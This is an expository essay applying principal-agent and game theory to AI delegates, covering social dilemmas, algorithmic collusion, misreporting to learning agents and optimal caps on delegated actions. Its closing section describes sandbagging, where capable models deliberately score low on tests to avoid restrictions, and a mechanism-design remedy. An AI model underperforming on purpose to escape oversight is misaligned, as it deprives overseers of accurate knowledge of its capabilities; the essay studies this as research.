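# When principals should change the rules their AI delegates face instead of their instructions

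## Principals, delegates and the game between them

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by repeatedly planning, acting through its tools and observing the result. Most newer agents run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, so people can instruct them in ordinary sentences. Firms and individuals have begun to let such agents buy, sell, negotiate and share out resources for them. For example, Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to bargain with its suppliers, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government. In mid-2026 the suppliers' negotiators were still human.

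When both sides use agents, an owner can get a bad result even if each agent does exactly what its owner asked, because the result also depends on the other agent. Owners can respond by changing their agents' orders or training. They can also change the rules the agents face: what they can do, say and find out, and what follows from their choices.

### Delegation

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) defines delegation as one entity charging another with fulfilling its goals. Economists call the first entity the principal and the second the agent. Since "agent" also means any AI system that acts, "delegate" is clearer for an AI agent that acts for a principal. The principal may be a person, a company or a public body. It delegates because the delegate has more skill, knowledge or time, and it benefits from these only if it leaves the delegate some freedom to act. Korinek and Balwit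 add that this freedom creates problems when the principal and delegate have different goals.

Principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies such problems, was developed around human workers. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies it to AI and illustrates it with a gold mine. The mine's owner cannot see how hard a miner works, only whether he finds gold. Under a flat wage the miner shirks, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for finding gold gives the miner enough reason to work hard, and the expected profit rises to about $1,433. The bonus changes what the miner gets for each choice but leaves his goals the same. With an AI delegate, the principal or developer can also try to set the goals.

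Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a small-scale example of a market in which AI agents acted for both buyers and sellers. Claude agents traded used belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed each employee about what to sell, what to buy, at what prices and in what style, and the answers went into the system prompt, the text that the employee's agent received before it started work. The agents then met in an office chat channel, where they got turns at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without any employee's approval, and the employees then handed over the real goods. The employees' interview answers were instructions, while the channel, the available moves and the turn-taking were features of the market that applied to every agent whatever its prompt contained.

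### A game for two firms

In a delegation game, several principals' delegates interact and the principals bear the outcome. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) describes this as two games over the same actions. Only the delegates act, but they and their principals may value each combination of actions differently. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a seafront road. The cars score the routes by speed and comfort and lose points for congestion if both pick the same road, while a passenger might prefer the view. The paper also measures how far the delegates' values diverge from the principals'.

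A delegate's action set is the list of actions it is able to take. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, and higher is better. Suppose that firms A and B rent one pool of computing capacity, and that each has a delegate running its jobs there. Each delegate can keep to its half of the pool (cooperate) or take more (defect). Keeping to its half costs a firm 1 unit of profit and spares the other firm a loss of 2, because overuse slows down the other's work. That gives the following payoffs, with firm A's first in each cell:

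| | B's delegate cooperates | B's delegate defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A's delegate cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A's delegate defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B's delegate cooperates, A's delegate earns its firm 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B's delegate defects, A's delegate earns its firm 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns 1 more either way, so in game theory terms it strictly dominates cooperating. B's delegate faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each firm gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

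Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of this game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. If one delegate switches from mutual defection to cooperation, its firm's payoff falls from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a delegate that switches alone to defection raises its firm's payoff from 2 to 3. This game is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. In a social dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but all are worse off if all defect. The reasoning assumes a single round, simultaneous choices and no consequences beyond the payoffs in the table. Future dealings between the firms, a fine or a binding contract could each change the result.

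Recent language models behave much as the theory predicts. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models from 2024 and 2025 play this game, with the same payoffs, and three other social dilemmas. They told each model to maximise its own points. Five of the six nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned step by step before answering. The oldest, OpenAI's GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. On a scale where 0 is universal defection and 100 is universal cooperation, average payoffs were about 7. The researchers then simulated users who keep switching to the models that earn more. The more cooperative models disappeared from the simulated population, and the average fell to about 2. Because the models were told to maximise their own points, the result describes delegates of purely self-interested principals and leaves open how the same models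 would act under other instructions.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of interacting agents by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when delegates share a goal but their actions conflict. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, although neither driver had anything to gain from blocking the vehicle. Models without the special training failed twice.

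Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, to mean any outcome among delegates with different goals that could be made better for some of them without being made worse for the others. The two-firm game ends in conflict in this sense, and restaurant bookings could too. An assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. If many diners' assistants did this, restaurants would appear fully booked while half their tables were empty. Piatti and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which language models fish a shared lake, graze a common pasture or limit pollution. The best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

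Collusion is cooperation between delegates that harms third parties or breaks the principals' rules. Many German petrol stations adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017, and a study found that margins rose where stations had competitors. Hammond and colleagues, citing a 2020 version of the study, put the rise at 28% in markets with two stations. Reid and colleagues, citing the version published in 2024, give about 36% for markets with two or three. The algorithms had no explicit means of communicating. Two stations that can each hold a high price or undercut the other may well face the same payoff table as the two firms with the computing pool, with holding the high price as cooperation. But making cooperation easier is an improvement in the firms' case and a harm in this one, because the drivers who pay the high price are not players in the game.

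### Instructions and rules

Instructions are what a principal or developer tells a delegate to do or value, with nothing outside the delegate to enforce them. They include the system prompt and the user's messages. Training also counts as an instruction here because it changes what the delegate tries to do. Rules are features of the environment that hold whatever the delegate is trying to do. They determine the available actions, the channels (the means by which delegates exchange messages or learn about each other), the payoffs and the enforcement.

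Changing a delegate's instructions and changing its rules affect different parts of the two-firm game. Suppose firm A tells its delegate to maximise the two firms' combined profit. If B's delegate cooperates, cooperating yields a total of 4 and defecting yields 3. If B's delegate defects, the totals are 3 and 2. A's delegate therefore cooperates in both cases. But the instruction doesn't change the firms' own payoffs, so if B has given no such instruction, B's delegate defects and A earns 0.

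Suppose instead that the pool's owner reliably charges 2 units for every overdraft. A firm's payoff from defection then falls from 3 to 1 if the other delegate cooperates, and from 1 to −1 if the other defects, so two entirely selfish delegates will cooperate. This charge is a sanction, a penalty that someone imposes after detecting a forbidden action. The owner could also cap each account at half the pool. This cap is a hard limit, a rule that makes an action impossible or stops it before it takes effect. Neither delegate can then defect, so the only possible result is 2 each.

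Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinction in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They separate interventions on the AI system itself, such as prompting and further training, from technical systems and shared protocols outside it. In their comparison with road safety, driver training corresponds to the first, and traffic lights, roundabouts and camera-enforced speed limits to the second. They regard the two as often complementary, which seems right, since drivers still need training even where the traffic lights are excellent.

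Even if a sentence in a prompt can produce cooperation, there are reasons to change the rules. Tewolde and colleagues argue that prompts and training depend on well-meaning users and model providers to apply them. Reid and colleagues argue that a firm whose agents spare a shared resource will soon lose out to competitors whose agents do not. Instructions may also achieve less than intended. In Anthropic's market, employees who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay significantly less as buyers, and as sellers they got no significantly better price once the researchers allowed for their higher asking prices.

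### Where the line falls

In doubtful cases, a limit is a rule if something outside the delegate would prevent the forbidden action or lower the delegate's payoff from it, even if the delegate were determined to take it. Otherwise, the limit is an instruction. For example, a system prompt may state that "each firm may use at most half the pool". If the pool hands out any amount on request, that sentence is an instruction. If the pool's software refuses requests for more than half, the limit is a rule, even if no prompt mentions it.

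An announced fine is both a rule and a piece of information. The charge is a rule because it lowers the payoff of whoever overdraws, while the announcement is information that changes what the delegate expects. Either can happen without the other. A fine that is announced but never collected can affect the delegate only in the way an instruction does. Charging the firm without announcing the fine doesn't change the delegate's choice until the delegate or its principal notices the loss. An experiment that introduces the announcement and the charge together therefore cannot show which of them changed the behaviour.

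Principals can agree to change either the rules their delegates face or the instructions they give them. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations sharing a resource might commit to putting usage limits into their agents' permissions or sustainability goals into their agents' specifications. Both commitments bind the organisations, but for the delegate the limit is a rule and the goal is an instruction.

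Penalties in training are harder to classify. A developer might penalise a model thousands of times in simulation for overdrawing. Those penalties end before the model goes to work and leave only a tendency inside it, so they count as training. A fine that continues while the delegate works is a rule, even if the delegate learns from it.

A rule may also cover less than it appears to. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent that exchange an order through a fixed form, with the entries "coffee, quantity 18, delivery 03-07-2026". If the platform rejects every other format, the form is a rule about the channel. But the form doesn't fix the unit or the order of day and month, so the buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March and the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July.

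### Who controls which lever

Users control the everyday instructions to their own delegates, and developers control the training. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can change both the agents' instructions and the rules they face, but not what its model supplier has fixed in training. When several firms' delegates meet in a marketplace, each firm still instructs its own, while the platform (whose interests may differ from theirs) or a joint agreement sets the permitted actions, communication channels and penalties. Reid and colleagues describe an open internet where no central authority sets rules for everyone and common standards depend on voluntary adoption.

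Regulators mostly work through the other parties, for instance by fining a firm or requiring a platform to keep records. Korinek and Balwit explain why outsiders have a role. They call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it also takes account of everyone else it affects. An operator may be content with direct alignment, so social alignment will generally require pressure from social norms, laws, markets or the technical architecture.

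In the two-firm game, A can rewrite its own delegate's prompt at any time, but it can cap the pool only with the cooperation of the pool's owner or an agreement with B that someone will enforce.

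## Why faithful delegates can still produce bad outcomes

A delegate is faithful if it wants what its principal wants and pursues it competently. Both delegates in the two-firm game are faithful, yet each firm ends up with 1 when both could have had 2. Sourbut and colleagues worked out how large such losses can be and how much of the loss principals could remove by controlling each delegate better.

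### Control and cooperation

A control failure occurs between a principal and its own delegate, and a cooperation failure occurs among the delegates. Either can happen because the goals differ (an alignment problem) or because the delegates are bad at reaching them (a capability problem).

Better control can fix the problem in the paper's example of two self-driving cars, whose values differ from their passengers'. Each car values an empty motorway at 6 and an empty seafront road at 2. If both cars choose the same road, its value to each car falls by 3 for the motorway or 2 for the seafront. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it. That outcome is worth a combined 5 to the passengers. They would get 10 if the first car took the seafront, whose view its passenger likes, and the second took the motorway. If each car had its own passenger's values, this split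 would be an equilibrium, though not the only one. The two firms can't fix their problem this way, because their delegates already value exactly what the firms value.

Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

| Measure | What it compares | Meaning of a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | A delegate's preferences with its principal's | The two have identical preferences |
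| Individual capability | A delegate's payoff with the best and worst it could have got, given what the others did | The delegate made the best possible reply |
| Collective alignment | Each delegate's preferences with those of an imaginary delegate that cares only about total welfare | All delegates have identical preferences |
| Collective capability | The delegates' average payoff with the worst Nash equilibrium and the best possible outcome | The delegates reach the best possible outcome |

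Doubling all of a player's payoffs leaves its preferences unchanged, so the alignment measures first put everyone's payoffs on a common scale. In the paper's worked example, the first car's individual alignment is 1/3, the second's is 5/6, and their collective alignment is 1/3. In the two-firm game, both delegates have an individual alignment of 1, but their collective alignment is only about 0.05 on the scale used in the paper's experiments.

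Collective capability counts any means by which delegates cooperate, including communication, commitments and institutions. It therefore takes in much of what the rules provide.

### The bound on the principals' loss

The principals' welfare regret is the highest average payoff they could have had minus the average they actually get. The paper's main theorem puts an upper limit on it. In simplified notation:

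regret ≤ (4K/n) Σ sᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(E − M) + (1 − CC)(B − E)] + R

The sum on the left is the loss from misalignment between principals and their delegates. Here n is the number of principals, IAᵢ is the individual alignment of delegate i, and sᵢ measures how much principal i has at stake across the possible outcomes. K is a constant that depends on the measure of distance between preferences. If every delegate is perfectly aligned with its own principal, the sum is zero.

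The term in square brackets is the delegates' own shortfall, which r converts into the principals' units. B is the best average payoff the delegates could reach, and E is their average in the worst Nash equilibrium. M is the worst average they could get if their mistakes are as large as their individual capabilities allow, so E − M is the loss from individual mistakes. This loss can be large even when the game itself is favorable. Sourbut and colleagues construct games whose only equilibrium is ideal for everyone, but in which slightly imperfect delegates may get almost the worst result. B − E is what the delegates could gain by cooperating, and 1 − CC is the share of that gain they miss, where CC is collective capability.

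R covers mismatched scales. Suppose firm A's delegate counts each unit of A's profit as ten points, while firm B's delegate counts each unit of B's profit as one. Both delegates are perfectly aligned with their firms, but if they cooperate to maximise their combined points, they will take 5 units from B to earn 1 for A. R is zero if all delegates use the same conversion rate or all have the same preferences.

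Perfect alignment with one's own principal therefore removes only one source of loss. If the delegates also make no mistakes and use the same scale, the remaining limit on the loss is r(1 − CC)(B − E). For the two firms, r is 1, B is 2, E is 1, and CC is 0 because the delegates have no means of cooperating. The limit is then 1, which is exactly what the firms lose on average. Better control of either delegate can't reduce this loss, but a rule such as the pool owner's charge of 2 per overdraft can. Under that charge, both delegates cooperate, so E rises to 2 and the limit falls to 0.

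The loss can be far worse than in the two-firm game. The paper describes a prisoner's dilemma on a scale from 0 to 1 whose only equilibrium can be arbitrarily close to 0 while the best outcome is equally close to 1. Even nearly identical goals may not prevent such a loss. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name an amount and both receive the lower one, with a small bonus for whoever named it and a small penalty for the other. Both want high claims, but each gains by claiming slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to make the lowest claim. As the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment and the share of welfare lost both approach 1.

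The theorem is partly true by definition. Collective capability measures how well the delegates did together, so a low score shows that they failed to cooperate but not why. The theorem is useful because it shows what problems remain after every principal has solved its own control problem.

Sourbut and colleagues checked the bound on randomly generated games. They set three of the measures to 0.9, varied the fourth from 0 to 1, and generated 25 games of about ten outcomes at each step. The principals' welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the paper attributes to the ease of coordinating in small games. The pattern persisted in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, where the bound was looser. The experiments involved no AI systems. A program picked outcomes that fitted the chosen scores, so the results confirm the mathematics but give little idea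 of how often real delegates face a severe dilemma.

Further experiments tried to estimate the four measures from observed play. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because an observer sees only the outcomes that the delegates reach. An observer can distinguish individual from collective capability only by watching the delegates both alone and together.

### The cost of cooperating alone

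Sourbut and colleagues take each principal's delegate as given. But principals choose their delegates' instructions, and they may consider what other principals have chosen when they do.

Suppose each firm can give its delegate one of two orders, "maximise our profit" or "keep to half the pool". The choice between orders has the same payoffs as the choice between actions, so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. If A alone switches from the profit order to the cooperative one, A's payoff falls from 1 to 0 and B's rises from 1 to 3. Each firm therefore has reason not to give the cooperative order, even though both would get 2 if both gave it.

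A player who cooperates alone loses more in a larger group. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which each player keeps 1 unit or contributes it to a common fund, which doubles the contributions and splits the result equally. Everyone gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. A lone contributor gives up 1 and gets back 2 divided by the number of players, for a net loss of 0.5 in a group of 4 and about 0.97 in a group of 64.

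They then simulated how users' instructions would evolve. Three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) wrote strategies under either a selfish or a collective prompt and turned them into code. Each of 512 simulated users picked a model and a prompt, played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64, and tended to copy users who had earned more. The games were the contribution game, a collective-risk game in which disaster strikes unless half the group contributes, and a game with a shared resource that regrows if players harvest with restraint. The table gives averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations, with welfare scaled from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

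| Game | Groups of 4: users with collective prompt | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: users with collective prompt | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Small groups probably did better because some happened to consist entirely of collective users, who then earned enough for others to copy them. Large groups were almost always mixed. The simulated users could see what others earned and had no brand loyalty or switching costs, so real users would probably adopt selfish prompts more slowly. Willis and colleagues present the result as an indication of risk, not a forecast.

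*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), by contrast, found that models' bias towards cooperation survived selection in populations of 12. The paper leaves open whether the difference comes from how strategies spread or from the size of the population. Group size mattered a great deal in Willis and colleagues' simulation, so I expect size to be part of the explanation.

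If delegates meet repeatedly, a principal can also do better than having its delegate cooperate unconditionally. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a small model to cooperate selectively in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model earned nearly the full cooperative payoff with copies of itself and with an agent that always cooperated, and it defected against an agent that always defected. A principal could adopt such a delegate at little risk, even if no other principal did. But the delegate must be able to identify defectors and respond to them individually, which is hard in a group of 64 where each player learns only how many others cooperated.

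### What users tell their learning agents

Besides choosing whether an agent cooperates, users can choose what to tell it. In online markets, users give many agents facts, such as what a customer is worth or what a product costs to make, and the agents then learn by trial and error how best to act on them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, ask whether users should tell these agents the truth.

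In their model, each user enters parameters into an agent, and the agents then play the same game many times. The agents minimise regret, meaning that over time each does about as well as the best single action would have done against what the others actually played. This is different from the welfare regret above. A user's payoff is the long-run average, calculated from the true parameters whatever the user entered. The users are therefore playing a "meta-game" in which their moves are the reports they make to their agents. Kolumbus and Nisan call the meta-game manipulation-free if truthful reporting by everyone is a Nash equilibrium.

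A user can gain by giving their agent false numbers, even though each agent does its best with the numbers it gets. The other agents learn from what the user's agent does, so a false report can change their behaviour in the user's favour.

In the paper's example, two firms sell the same product. The market price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. Each firm tells its agent a production cost, and the agents settle on the equilibrium outputs for the reported costs. The last row of the table follows from the same formulas but is not part of that example.

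| Costs reported by A and B | A's profit | B's profit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (the truth) | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.67 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.63 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.60 |
| 5/8 and 5/8 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.75 |

If A understates its cost, its agent produces more than is good for A at the current price. B's agent learns to produce less in response, and A earns more as a result. B has the same incentive, and in the meta-game's equilibrium both report a cost of 2/5. Each then earns 0.020, less than if both had told the truth. Both firms would earn more if they both overstated their costs, but neither would keep doing so while the other did. This is again a prisoner's dilemma between the principals. Their customers benefit, because they pay 0.60 instead of 0.67.

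Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in markets of this type, truthful reporting is an equilibrium only if both firms have zero costs or at least one firm would produce nothing under truthful reports. Misreporting never raises the price in equilibrium, and if both firms stay in the market, neither gains from misreporting. But a firm with much lower costs than its rival can sometimes understate them so far that the rival stops producing, and it then earns more than it would under truthful reporting.

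In other games, misreporting can help both users. In one of the paper's examples, a user has a dominant action and gets a payoff of 2 under truthful reports. If that user greatly exaggerates one payoff from the other action, their agent plays it half the time, the opposing agent adjusts, and the user's true payoff approaches 3.5. If the second user then misreports too, the payoffs approach 3 and 4, and both users do better than under truthful reports. A false report here works like a commitment to move first, which the other agent has to adjust to.

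A third class of games resembles matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. A user can gain by misreporting if the other is honest, but in the equilibrium of the meta-game both users get the same payoffs as if both had been honest. In these two-action games, honesty is an equilibrium only if both players choose between their actions with the same probabilities.

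Kolumbus and Nisan report a related reversal for auctions. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders normally do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. But when learning agents bid for them, users gain by misreporting that value to their agents. In a first-price auction, where people normally bid less than the item is worth to them, users do best by reporting their true value to their agents.

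These results concern regret-minimising algorithms that play for a long time, and a language model given a prompt may behave quite differently. But the incentive extends to other settings of a learning agent. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025), designers of simulated route-choosing agents pick how fast the agents learn or how often they experiment. A designer's best reply to a population with high settings is to choose low ones, and vice versa.

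### When one operator instructs every delegate

The argument so far assumes that each principal sets only its own delegate's instructions. If a single operator instructs both delegates in the two-firm game to maximise combined profit, both cooperate and each firm gets 2.

On the scale from the paper's experiments, this order lowers each delegate's individual alignment with its own firm from 1 to about 0.42 but doubles each firm's payoff. Sourbut and colleagues conclude that good outcomes in general require solving all four problems. The two-firm game is an exception because less faithful delegates serve both firms better, as long as both firms have them.

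An operator can also influence whether agents cooperate by choosing the reward they are trained on. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards became cooperative, while agents trained on their own rewards would exploit a partner that let them.

Giving every delegate the same cooperative instruction does not guarantee a good outcome. In Willis and colleagues' shared-resource game, all-collective groups of Claude or GPT strategies did well at every size, but an all-collective group of 64 Gemini strategies reached only 50% of the welfare scale. In the collective-risk game, only half the players need to contribute, and all-collective groups wasted effort by contributing too much. A single operator could fix this by telling half the delegates to contribute and half not to, but separate principals would each want their delegate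 to be in the half that doesn't contribute.

A company that runs its own fleet of agents can act as such an operator. A model provider could do something similar through training or default prompts. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* argues that delegates that put some weight on others' welfare may be useful even under good rules. But an operator serving competing sellers could also produce collusion by telling both agents that costs are 5/8. The sellers would then earn more, and their customers would pay 0.75.

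### When principals can check each other's instructions

Separate principals can escape the dilemma if each can see the other's instructions and make its own depend on them. Suppose A gives the order "cooperate if the other delegate carries this same order, and otherwise defect". If B gives the same order, both get 2. If B instead tells its delegate to maximise profit, both delegates defect and B gets 1, so B has no reason to switch. A also risks nothing by giving the order first, because it still gets 1 against a selfish delegate, whereas it would get 0 by cooperating unconditionally.

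In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) studied human delegates and proved that when everyone knows the delegates' contracts, the right contracts can make any Pareto-optimal outcome the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse, and subgame perfection rules out threats that a player would not carry out. Pareto optimality here counts only the players' own welfare, so two sellers could use such contracts to keep prices high.

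Secrecy largely removes this power. If B can't see A's instructions, they can't influence what B tells its delegate, so A might as well choose whatever is best for A. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) showed that unobservable contracts cannot serve as commitments if an ordinary contract already solves the problems between principal and agent and the two have the same preferences over income and effort, but that they sometimes can when these conditions fail.

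*Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* describes the argument for conditional orders as a widespread intuition whose correctness is still in question. Such orders are circular, since each refers to the other. One way to avoid the circularity is to use computer programs, because a program can compare another program's text with its own before it acts. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language-model agents submit Python programs that play for them, and each agent's opponents can read its program before play begins. Principals who can make commitments this way might also agree to have their delegates play a different game, an idea that *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* develops.

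All this requires B to know that A's delegate will follow the instructions A shows, and that A can't replace them after B has committed. Something outside the delegates has to guarantee this. A platform could do so by publishing the instructions and locking them before play, but then the principals would have changed the rules as well as the instructions.

Seeing a language-model delegate's prompt is also weaker evidence of how it will act than reading a program would be. Willis and colleagues tested their collective strategies for the contribution game against every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a short game. Claude's strategies cooperated 68% of the time, GPT's 67% and Gemini's only 39%, although all three models received the same kind of prompt.

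## Limiting what delegates may do

A principal unsure how a delegate will act on instructions can limit what the delegate is able to do. For example, a company could let a purchasing agent order stock but have its payment system reject any order above a set amount. The limit may also block a larger order that the agent has good reason to place. Economists have worked out how tight such limits should be for one principal and one delegate. With several delegates, a limit on one also changes what the others do, so a principal can gain by restricting even a delegate whose goals match the principal's exactly.

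### Holmström's problem

The economist Bengt Holmström introduced the basic model in 1977. The right decision depends on a fact, called the state, that the delegate knows and the principal doesn't. The delegate is also biased, so in each state it prefers a somewhat different action from the one the principal would choose. The principal can only decide which actions to permit, and can't pay or fine the delegate according to its choices. The delegate then takes the permitted action it likes best. As Ball and Gao explain in *Benefiting from Bias* (2023), freedom lets the delegate use its knowledge but also follow its bias.

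Suppose demand for a product, in thousands of units, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the purchasing agent can predict demand θ exactly. The company wants an order equal to θ. Its loss from ordering a is (a − θ)², so large errors are much worse than small ones. The agent's target is θ + b, perhaps because its training penalised empty shelves. If the company sets no limit, the agent orders that amount and the loss is always b². The company could instead ignore the agent and always order 1/2, for an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

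With a cap at c, the agent orders θ + b as long as this is below c, and otherwise orders c. For caps between b and 1, the company's expected loss is

L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫(c − θ)² dθ, with the integral running from c − b to 1,

which simplifies to

L(c) = cb² + (1 − c)³/3 − 2b³/3.

The slope of this function is b² − (1 − c)², so for biases up to 1/2, the loss is smallest at c = 1 − b.

| Bias b | Loss without a cap | Best cap | Loss with the best cap | Loss with one fixed order |
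|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.2, the cap of 0.8 binds when demand is above 0.6. Demand in those cases averages 0.8, so 0.8 is the best single order for them. Ball and Gao give the general version of this condition, in which the best cap is the action the principal would choose if it knew only that the cap was binding. When demand is below 0.6, the cap does nothing and the agent still orders 0.2 too much, so the cap removes only about a quarter of the loss. With a bias of 0.5, the agent always orders exactly what the best cap allows, so the company gains nothing from the agent's knowledge.

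### When a simple cap is best

Forbidding orders in the middle of the range would make things worse here. Suppose the company bans all orders between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent that would have ordered 0.45 will then order 0.4, and one that would have ordered 0.55 will order 0.6. These changes cancel out, so orders are still 0.2 too high on average, and they are also less accurate. A cap works better because it can only push orders down. Holmström proved that in this setting, with a constant bias, the best set of permitted actions is an unbroken range, or interval.

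Gaps between permitted actions are useful when a delegate reacts too little to what it knows. Suppose an agent, when free to choose, orders 0.4 plus a fifth of demand, so its orders range only from 0.4 to 0.6. The company's expected loss is then 0.053. If the company permits only orders of 0.25 and 0.75, the agent picks the smaller when demand is below a half and the larger when demand is above a half, and the expected loss falls to 0.021.

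Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, worked out when an interval is best for a much wider range of biases. Their test uses a quantity called the backward bias:

T(θ) = F(θ) × (the delegate's ideal action in state θ − the principal's average ideal action over all states up to θ).

F(θ) is the probability that the state is θ or lower. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates one of Alonso and Matouschek's results. If T is strictly convex, meaning that its graph against the delegate's ideal action curves upward throughout, the best permitted set is empty, a single decision or an interval. T curves upward for the agent that always orders too much, where it is θ²/2 + bθ, but downward for the timid agent, where it is 0.4θ − 0.3θ². Alonso and Matouschek also show that their conditions for an interval hold whenever the two parties'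 preferences are similar enough.

Price regulation has the same structure. A regulator doesn't know a monopolist's costs, and the monopolist prefers higher prices than the regulator does. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) shows that if demand is linear and the distribution of costs has a single peak, the best rule is a price cap. The cap should be higher if the firm can leave the market, because a firm with high costs would stop selling under a lower one.

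Permitted sets with gaps are also common. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025), in *Generalized Delegation*, mention hospitals that let volunteers choose only among fixed shifts, and charities that suggest a few donation amounts. They give general conditions under which such menus, or mixtures of ranges and single actions, are best.

The results change if the delegate has to spend effort to learn the state. Ball and Gao find that for a small bias, the best permitted set has both a cap and a gap around the action the delegate would take if it had learned nothing. An uninformed purchasing agent with a bias of b would order 0.5 + b, so the company would forbid orders close to that amount to give the agent more to gain from studying demand. For some levels of required effort, the principal even prefers a slightly biased delegate to an unbiased one, because the principal loses less by forbidding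 the delegate's favourite uninformed action when it differs from its own.

### Caps for an AI whose bias is unknown

In the stock example, the company knows exactly how biased its agent is. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) uses the same quadratic losses to study AI agents whose bias and capabilities the principal doesn't know. A cap in this model can represent a spending limit or the permissions a user gives an agent.

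Suppose first that only the bias is uncertain and that it never exceeds 1/2. The formula for a common cap then becomes 1 − √E[b²], where E[b²] is the average squared bias. If the bias is known to be 0.2, the cap is 0.8 and the expected loss is 0.029. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, its average is still 0.2, but the best common cap falls to about 0.72 and the expected loss rises to 0.044. So the principal would benefit from learning more about the agent, even if the agent's expected bias stayed the same.

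Asking the agent about its bias doesn't help if the answer only determines its cap, because every agent that wants higher actions will give the answer that gets it the highest cap. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows more generally that if large errors hurt the principal sufficiently more than small ones, the principal should set the same cap for every agent, whatever the distribution of biases.

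*Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2026) considers a principal that prepares for the worst case instead of relying on probabilities. Letting the delegate choose within an interval is still best when the decision has one dimension, such as an amount of money. But uncertainty about the delegate's preferences can justify more freedom, including permission for actions the principal itself would never take. So uncertainty can justify a looser or a tighter limit, depending on how the principal weighs the possibilities.

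#### Tests that a capable model can fail on purpose

AI companies test a model's capabilities before deciding how widely to deploy it and with what safeguards. A weak model can't fake a good result on such a test, but a capable one could deliberately do badly, which is called sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models sandbagged after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

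In the model, an AI's capability c is the highest action it can take, and the principal knows how the AI's bias b(c) depends on c. The principal sets a cap on the AI's actions for each test score. This works only if a higher score never brings a tighter cap, since a capable AI would otherwise score low on purpose to get the looser one.

Their Proposition 3 shows that if more capable models are less biased, the best cap is the lower of c and 1 − b(c), where c is the model's capability and b(c) is its bias. This cap rises with capability, so no model gains by sandbagging, and the principal does as well as if it could observe capability and bias directly.

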